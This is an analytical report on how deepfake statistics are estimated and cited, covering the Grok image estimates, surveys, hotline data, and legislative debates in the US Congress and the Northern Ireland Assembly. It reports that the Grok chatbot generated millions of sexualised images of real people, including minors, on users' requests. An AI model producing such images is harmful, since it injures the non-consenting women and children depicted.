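The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that researches online abuse, randomly sampled 20,000 of about 4.6 million Grok images from 29 December to 8 January, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. With the help of AI, it classed 12,995 of them as sexualised and from this estimated a total of 3,002,712. Chance would normally shift that estimate by only about 1%. The estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it is based on 101 images in the sample, and chance could shift it by about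 20% either way.

The definition matters much more than chance. The Center counted men and children as well as women, and it included anyone in underwear or swimwear, in a sexual position or covered in a fluid meant to look sexual. A third study supports the idea that this explains much of the gap between the two estimates. *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), by the European research group AI Forensics, found people in minimal clothing in 53% of more than 20,000 Grok images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. That works out at about 43% of all the images, close to the newspaper's 41%.

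The Center did not examine the original photos or the users' requests, and it did not determine whether anyone had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Many women plainly had not, and some protested publicly on X, but the figure of three million is an estimate of sexualised images, not of non-consensual ones. An entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), nevertheless describes all of the roughly three million as non-consensual. It also records them as a single incident, and the monitor lists the same affair again under *Grok AI Under Global Scrutiny for Generating Sexualized and Abusive Deepfake Content* (2026).

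Resemble AI seems to have used the Center's estimate. Three million is 87% of 3.46 million, the share Resemble AI gave for Grok, and its *The Deepfake Watchlist* (2026) cites the Center's figure. If so, sexual material made up 17% of the attacks but at least 87% of the files. If the database counts the Grok affair as one attack, removing it would leave 820 attacks, still 17% of them sexual, but only about 460,000 files. Replacing the Center's estimate with the newspaper's 1.8 million would reduce the total to about 2.3 million files and Grok's share to about 80%.

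A count of attacks can help investigators or insurers who deal with separate cases, while a count of files better reflects the volume that a platform has to remove. Neither is enough to show how many people were harmed. The attacks Resemble AI counted had at least 15,736 documented victims, or one for every 220 files, but few of the people in the Grok pictures can have been documented individually.

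### Asking victims

Surveys can reach people whose cases never appear in the news. Thorn, an American child-protection charity, found that one in 17 young people had personally experienced deepfake imagery abuse and one in eight knew someone who had, according to Fortune (2026). One in 17 would be about 59 pupils in a school of 1,000. Resemble AI's database contains 311 sexual incidents worldwide for 2025. If Thorn's figure is even roughly right, the database must have missed the great majority of cases, even allowing for incidents with many victims.

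Surveys can miss cases because people cannot report a fake they don't know about, and Sensity thought the women in the Telegram pictures were probably unaware of them. Respondents may also differ in what they understand by deepfake abuse. Because the survey was about sexual abuse of young people, it cannot show what share of all deepfakes is sexual.

Helplines and hotlines record fewer cases but can examine the evidence. Hundreds of British under-18s have contacted the Report Remove service about faked or manipulated sexual images of themselves, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *Hundreds of British under-18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves* (2026). The foundation, which runs the service with the charity Childline, also assesses material from other sources. In 2025, its analysts judged 8,029 AI-generated images and videos to show realistic child sexual abuse, according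 to its *AI CSAM Report 2026* (2026). This is lower than the 23,000 sexualised images of children attributed to Grok in 11 days, but the foundation's analysts assessed each file individually, while the Grok figure is an extrapolation and includes children in swimwear.

### Why the figures disagree

Sexual material made up 96% of deepfakes in Deeptrace's 2019 count and 20% in Resemble AI's 2025 count, but the figures aren't comparable. Deeptrace counted videos and Resemble AI counted incidents, and Grok's images show how widely those two counts can differ. The companies' sources also pushed Deeptrace's figure up and Resemble AI's down. Deeptrace searched pornography sites, where nearly every deepfake is sexual, while Resemble AI relied on news stories, which don't cover each new video on a site that already has 40,000. A news database would have recorded hardly any of the 113,000 uploads that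 WIRED's anonymous researcher counted in 2023.

Sensity's 2024 data came directly from clients, and companies that sell protection against fraud and disinformation have a strong incentive to study those subjects most closely. They can record each case accurately and still give a lopsided picture of deepfakes as a whole.

The meaning of "deepfake" has also widened. In 2019 it almost always meant a face-swap video. Sensity's *Cognitive Warfare is Now Global, Digital, and Persistent* lists face swaps, people who never existed and synthetic voices as types of deepfake. The technology has changed, so it makes sense to count cloned voices. Resemble AI has gone much further. Its list of major deepfake incidents for the second quarter of 2025 included a court brief with nearly thirty defective citations, some to cases invented by AI, and the next quarter's list included AI-written books imitating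 footballers' autobiographies. Neither incident involved a faked face or voice. *The Deepfake Watchlist* (Ahmed, 2026) also classed school bomb threats as attacks, including one in an AI-generated voice. Counting such cases raises the total and so lowers the share that is sexual.

However, the wider meaning cannot explain most of the gap. Of Resemble AI's 2025 incidents involving video, the format Deeptrace had counted, 51% were attacks on someone's reputation, according to *Deepfake Threat Report*, a summary on Manufacturing.net. At most 49% could therefore have involved sexual material. Most of the difference must come from counting incidents instead of videos and from looking in newspapers instead of on pornography sites.

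## How the figures were used in policy debates

Politicians have mostly quoted the 96% figure, and the 98% figure from Security Hero's 2023 report, to support laws they already wanted. The earliest laws could not have depended on either figure. California's governor signed two of them in early October 2019, a few days before Deeptrace published its report. One was against deceptive videos of election candidates, and the other allowed people to sue over sexual deepfakes.

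For later laws, the order of events and the text of the bills give some idea of whether a figure changed anyone's mind or was only quoted in speeches.

### The US Congress

Members of Congress often left out where the figure came from and how old it was. At a U.S. House hearing in late 2023, one speaker described how boys at a New Jersey high school had circulated fake pornographic pictures of female classmates, then said a company had found that "more than 90 percent of deepfake images are pornographic". The speaker did not name the company. Deeptrace and Security Hero had both counted videos, not images.

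The 96% figure was most prominent in the campaign for the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version in March 2024. In her office's press release, *Rep. Ocasio-Cortez Leads Bipartisan, Bicameral Introduction of DEFIANCE Act* (2024), she said that 96% of deepfake videos "circulating online are nonconsensual pornography", but gave no source or year. The news site Common Dreams traced the number to Deeptrace's 2019 study, but added that all the videos in the study depicted women. All the pornography Deeptrace analysed did depict women, but most of the people in the YouTube videos it analysed were men.

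Ocasio-Cortez has also used a lower number for a broader claim. Her office quoted her as saying that over 90% of "all deepfake videos made" were non-consensual and sexually explicit. At a press conference in January 2026, she applied the same percentage to "all deepfake images that AI has generated", according to the transcript in *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates* (2026). The lower number resembles Sensity's range of 90 to 95% for the end of 2020, but that range covered only the deepfakes the company had found online. Nobody has counted every deepfake image generated, and many are never shared.

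Campaigners combined incompatible figures. The *DEFIANCE Act Endorsement Press Release* (2024) from AAUW, an American women's organisation, said that over 98% of deepfakes on the internet were pornography, that people had shared more than 500,000 deepfakes in 2023, and that the number was doubling every six months. The 98% matches Security Hero's report, which put the total at only 95,820 videos. The doubling time matches Sensity's figure for 2020.

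The percentage was probably not what persuaded Ocasio-Cortez. She has been a target of deepfake pornography herself, and in her January speech she argued from the harm to victims as well as from percentages. She also said that one in eight teenagers had a friend who had been targeted, and concluded that an American pupil "most likely" knew a victim, although by that figure most do not.

The Senate passed the bill in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. The Senate passed a new version on 13 January 2026. California Insider's coverage of that vote used Ocasio-Cortez's quotation from March 2024, and the 96% figure was by then more than six years old. The bill was still with the House Judiciary Committee in October 2026, according to *The DEFIANCE Act* (Colman, 2026).

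Supporters of the TAKE IT DOWN Act could argue for it without citing a percentage. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, whether the images are real or made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. The Congressional Record's *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes on Websites* (2025) shows that Gus Bilirakis of Florida opened the House debate on 28 April 2025 with a case from his district. A teacher had used AI and yearbook photos to make explicit images of his students, and Bilirakis said the police could not fully charge him under current law.

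A single case can also mislead. Federal law already banned realistic AI-generated explicit images of children, according to a survey of foreign laws in the Northern Ireland Department of Justice's *Legislative provision for deepfake offences* (2025). The gap Bilirakis described may therefore have been in Florida's law, or in how prosecutors used the federal one. The gap for adults was clearer because their protection varied by state. The Act became law in May 2025.

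### The Northern Ireland Assembly

On 26 January 2026 the Northern Ireland Assembly debated AI and online violence against women and girls. Three members quoted statistics, and FactCheckNI checked them. Connie Egan of the Alliance Party cited Security Hero's report for the claims that 98% of deepfake videos online were pornographic, that 99% of the victims of deepfake pornography were women and girls, and that the number of deepfakes had risen by 550% between 2019 and 2023. Diane Forsythe of the Democratic Unionist Party cited the same report, which she said had "assessed all deepfake videos online".

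Gerry Carroll of People Before Profit said that 96% of deepfakes were non-consensual pornography and that 99% of this material featured women. The 96% figure came from Deeptrace, but Deeptrace's 99% was the share of people depicted who worked in entertainment, not the share who were women. Carroll's office told fact-checkers that it had found the figures in a press release from the End Violence Against Women Coalition, a British campaign group, which cited Sensity.

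FactCheckNI concluded that each statistic "is supported by evidence", which is true in the sense that a published report contains each number or one very close to it. The fact-checkers noted that both reports came from cybersecurity companies, but their main caveat was that the technology was changing quickly, and they suggested preferring the 98% figure because it was newer. They did not consider whether a search concentrated on pornography sites could support a claim about all deepfakes. They also noted that a major international study, the *International AI Safety Report*, had highlighted the 2019 results, but it was quoting Deeptrace and so did not independently confirm them.

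The figures probably had little effect on the decision to legislate. Naomi Long, the justice minister, had announced new offences in April 2025, nine months before the debate. That June, her department quoted the 98% and 99% figures in a draft consultation paper, alongside a campaign group's estimate that the most popular deepfake sites held over 276,000 videos. That is almost three times as many as Security Hero had reported for the whole internet, so the department's percentages and its total came from inconsistent counts.

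The motion, recorded in the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Minutes of Proceedings* (2026), contained no percentage. It called for offences to be in place no later than in England and Wales, and members passed it without a recorded vote. Two months earlier, Egan had made the same case using a different figure, UN Women's 90 to 95%, according to 4NI's *Alliance MLA Backs 16 Days Against Violence Campaign* (2025).

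Ní Aodha reported in *Sexualised deepfakes created 'every day' in Northern Ireland, Assembly told* that Long had promised to legislate by March. No law had passed by then, and the difficulty was procedural. By May she was planning to add the offences to a bill on sentencing. The Northern Ireland Assembly Committee for Justice, which scrutinises her department, supported the aim but warned in its letter to her, *Deepfake Amendment* (2026), that the Speaker might rule the amendment outside the bill's scope. The offences were still a proposal at the end of August.

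### Errors in official and academic reports

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which an international group of experts wrote for governments, contains a more serious mistake. It quotes the 96% correctly and dates it to 2019, but then attributes to the same study a finding that "female entertainers" were the targets of 99% of deepfake abuse on deepfake pornography sites and 81% on YouTube, followed by "female politicians" with 12% on YouTube.

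The 99% is right, because everyone in the pornography Deeptrace analysed was a woman. But Ajder and colleagues gave the 81% and 12% for entertainers and politicians of either sex, respectively. Only 39% of the people in the YouTube videos were women, so female entertainers made up between 20% and 39%. Calling the videos abuse is also wrong, because the team chose these channels as examples of non-pornographic deepfakes, such as satire. FactCheckNI quoted the whole passage without correcting it, although its fact-checkers had also consulted the 2019 report.

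The same chapter of the safety report warned that reliable statistics on harm from fake content were lacking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeats this warning and leaves out the claim about female entertainers, but it no longer dates the 96% figure. "A 2019 study found" became "One study estimated" in the main text and "Studies show" in the chapter summary, so a reader would think the number was a current finding supported by several studies. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, repeated the undated version in its coverage.

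Another common error is to treat the two companies' percentages as a trend. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025), a paper on image generators, presents the 96% as a share of "all deepfake content online" and the 98% as a sign that the trend had "intensified by 2023". Different companies produced the two numbers, which differ by only two percentage points. If Deeptrace had found 335 fewer non-pornographic videos in 2019, its figure would also have been 98%.

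The 550% increase has been misreported more badly. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, cited eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, as saying that explicit deepfakes had increased by as much as 550% "year on year since 2019". Security Hero had given 550% as the increase over the whole period from 2019 to 2023, or about 60% a year. Growth of 550% every year would have turned Deeptrace's 14,678 videos into about 26 million by 2023.

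### Whether the figure helped

Henry Ajder has been more careful with the 96% figure than many of the people who quote it. In an October 2021 interview, he was told that 96% "of all deepfakes produced" depicted image abuse (Angler, 2021, *Henry Ajder*). He replied that it was 96% of the deepfake videos "we identified". For 2021, he estimated that non-consensual image abuse made up 90 to 95% of malicious uses of synthetic media. That estimate does not update the 96% figure because it excludes harmless uses, and Ajder said that tools for novelty face swaps had "really exploded". The pornographic share of all deepfakes could therefore have been falling while the abuse grew.

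The argument for the figure is that it turned attention from imagined election fakes to women whom deepfakes were already harming. Ajder said in the same interview that nobody had really known what the deepfake landscape looked like before the report, and that it had revealed "a highly gendered problem". Politicians have used the numbers to make this point. Egan quoted hers to show that online violence is a gendered issue, and the difference between 96% and 98% hardly matters for that purpose. But journalists and law professors had made the same point before October 2019, and California had already acted on it. The report gave their argument a number that was easy to repeat, which may explain why the figure spread, but nothing in these debates shows that it changed a vote.

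The objection to using these figures is that an old company estimate is now treated as a current measurement. The examples from 2026 support this. The new laws also have to deal with fake nude photographs, which the 2019 count left out. The claim that 96% of deepfake videos are pornographic does not show how many people have suffered this kind of abuse, or whether it is becoming more common. A survey cited in the 2026 safety report is more useful for estimating how many people have been affected. Of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had made non-consensual intimate images of them.

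A third view is that the harm to each victim justifies legal protection, whatever percentage of deepfakes are sexual. The Texan woman whose colleague showed her a fake sex video at work was wronged whether such videos make up 96% of deepfakes or 20%. The TAKE IT DOWN Act fits this view. It protects any "identifiable individual", man or woman, and prosecutors do not have to show that this kind of image is common. Its text does not repeat any of its supporters' misquotations.

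Other laws also define the offence by what someone did to another person. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for members of the Northern Ireland Assembly, compared the rules on sexual deepfakes of adults:

| Place | What the rules cover | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Publishing or threatening to publish; up to two years in prison | Law since May 2025 |
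| England and Wales | Creating or requesting, as well as sharing | Creation offence in an Act of 2025 |
| Scotland | Sharing | Government had consulted on a creation offence |
| Northern Ireland | Creating, requesting, sharing or threatening to share | Proposal only |
| European Union | Sharing or threatening to share | Member states have until June 2027 to comply |
| Australia (federal) | Transmitting; up to six years, or seven if the offender made the material | Law |
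| South Korea | Creating, up to seven years; possessing or watching, up to three | Law |

Scandals may also prompt governments to act faster than statistics do. Parliament had already approved the creation offence for England and Wales. On 12 January 2026, the technology secretary announced that the government would bring it into force "as a matter of urgency", according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Social Media* (2026). The announcement came less than two weeks after users of X began flooding Grok with requests for sexualised pictures.

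People who agree that victims need protection can still disagree about which law to adopt. Ajder did not think that his findings called for a wholly new set of laws. In December 2019 he told the European Science-Media Hub for *A scientist's opinion* (2019) that existing laws, or amended versions of them, could deal with much of the harm. Northern Ireland's Department of Justice proposed that prosecutors should have to prove that the maker intended to humiliate, alarm or distress the victim, or acted for sexual gratification. In England and Wales, prosecutors need only prove that the victim did not consent and that the maker had no reasonable belief in consent. Evidence about why people make these images, and how often prosecutors could prove their motives, would help to decide between the two approaches, but the 96% and 98% figures don't provide it.
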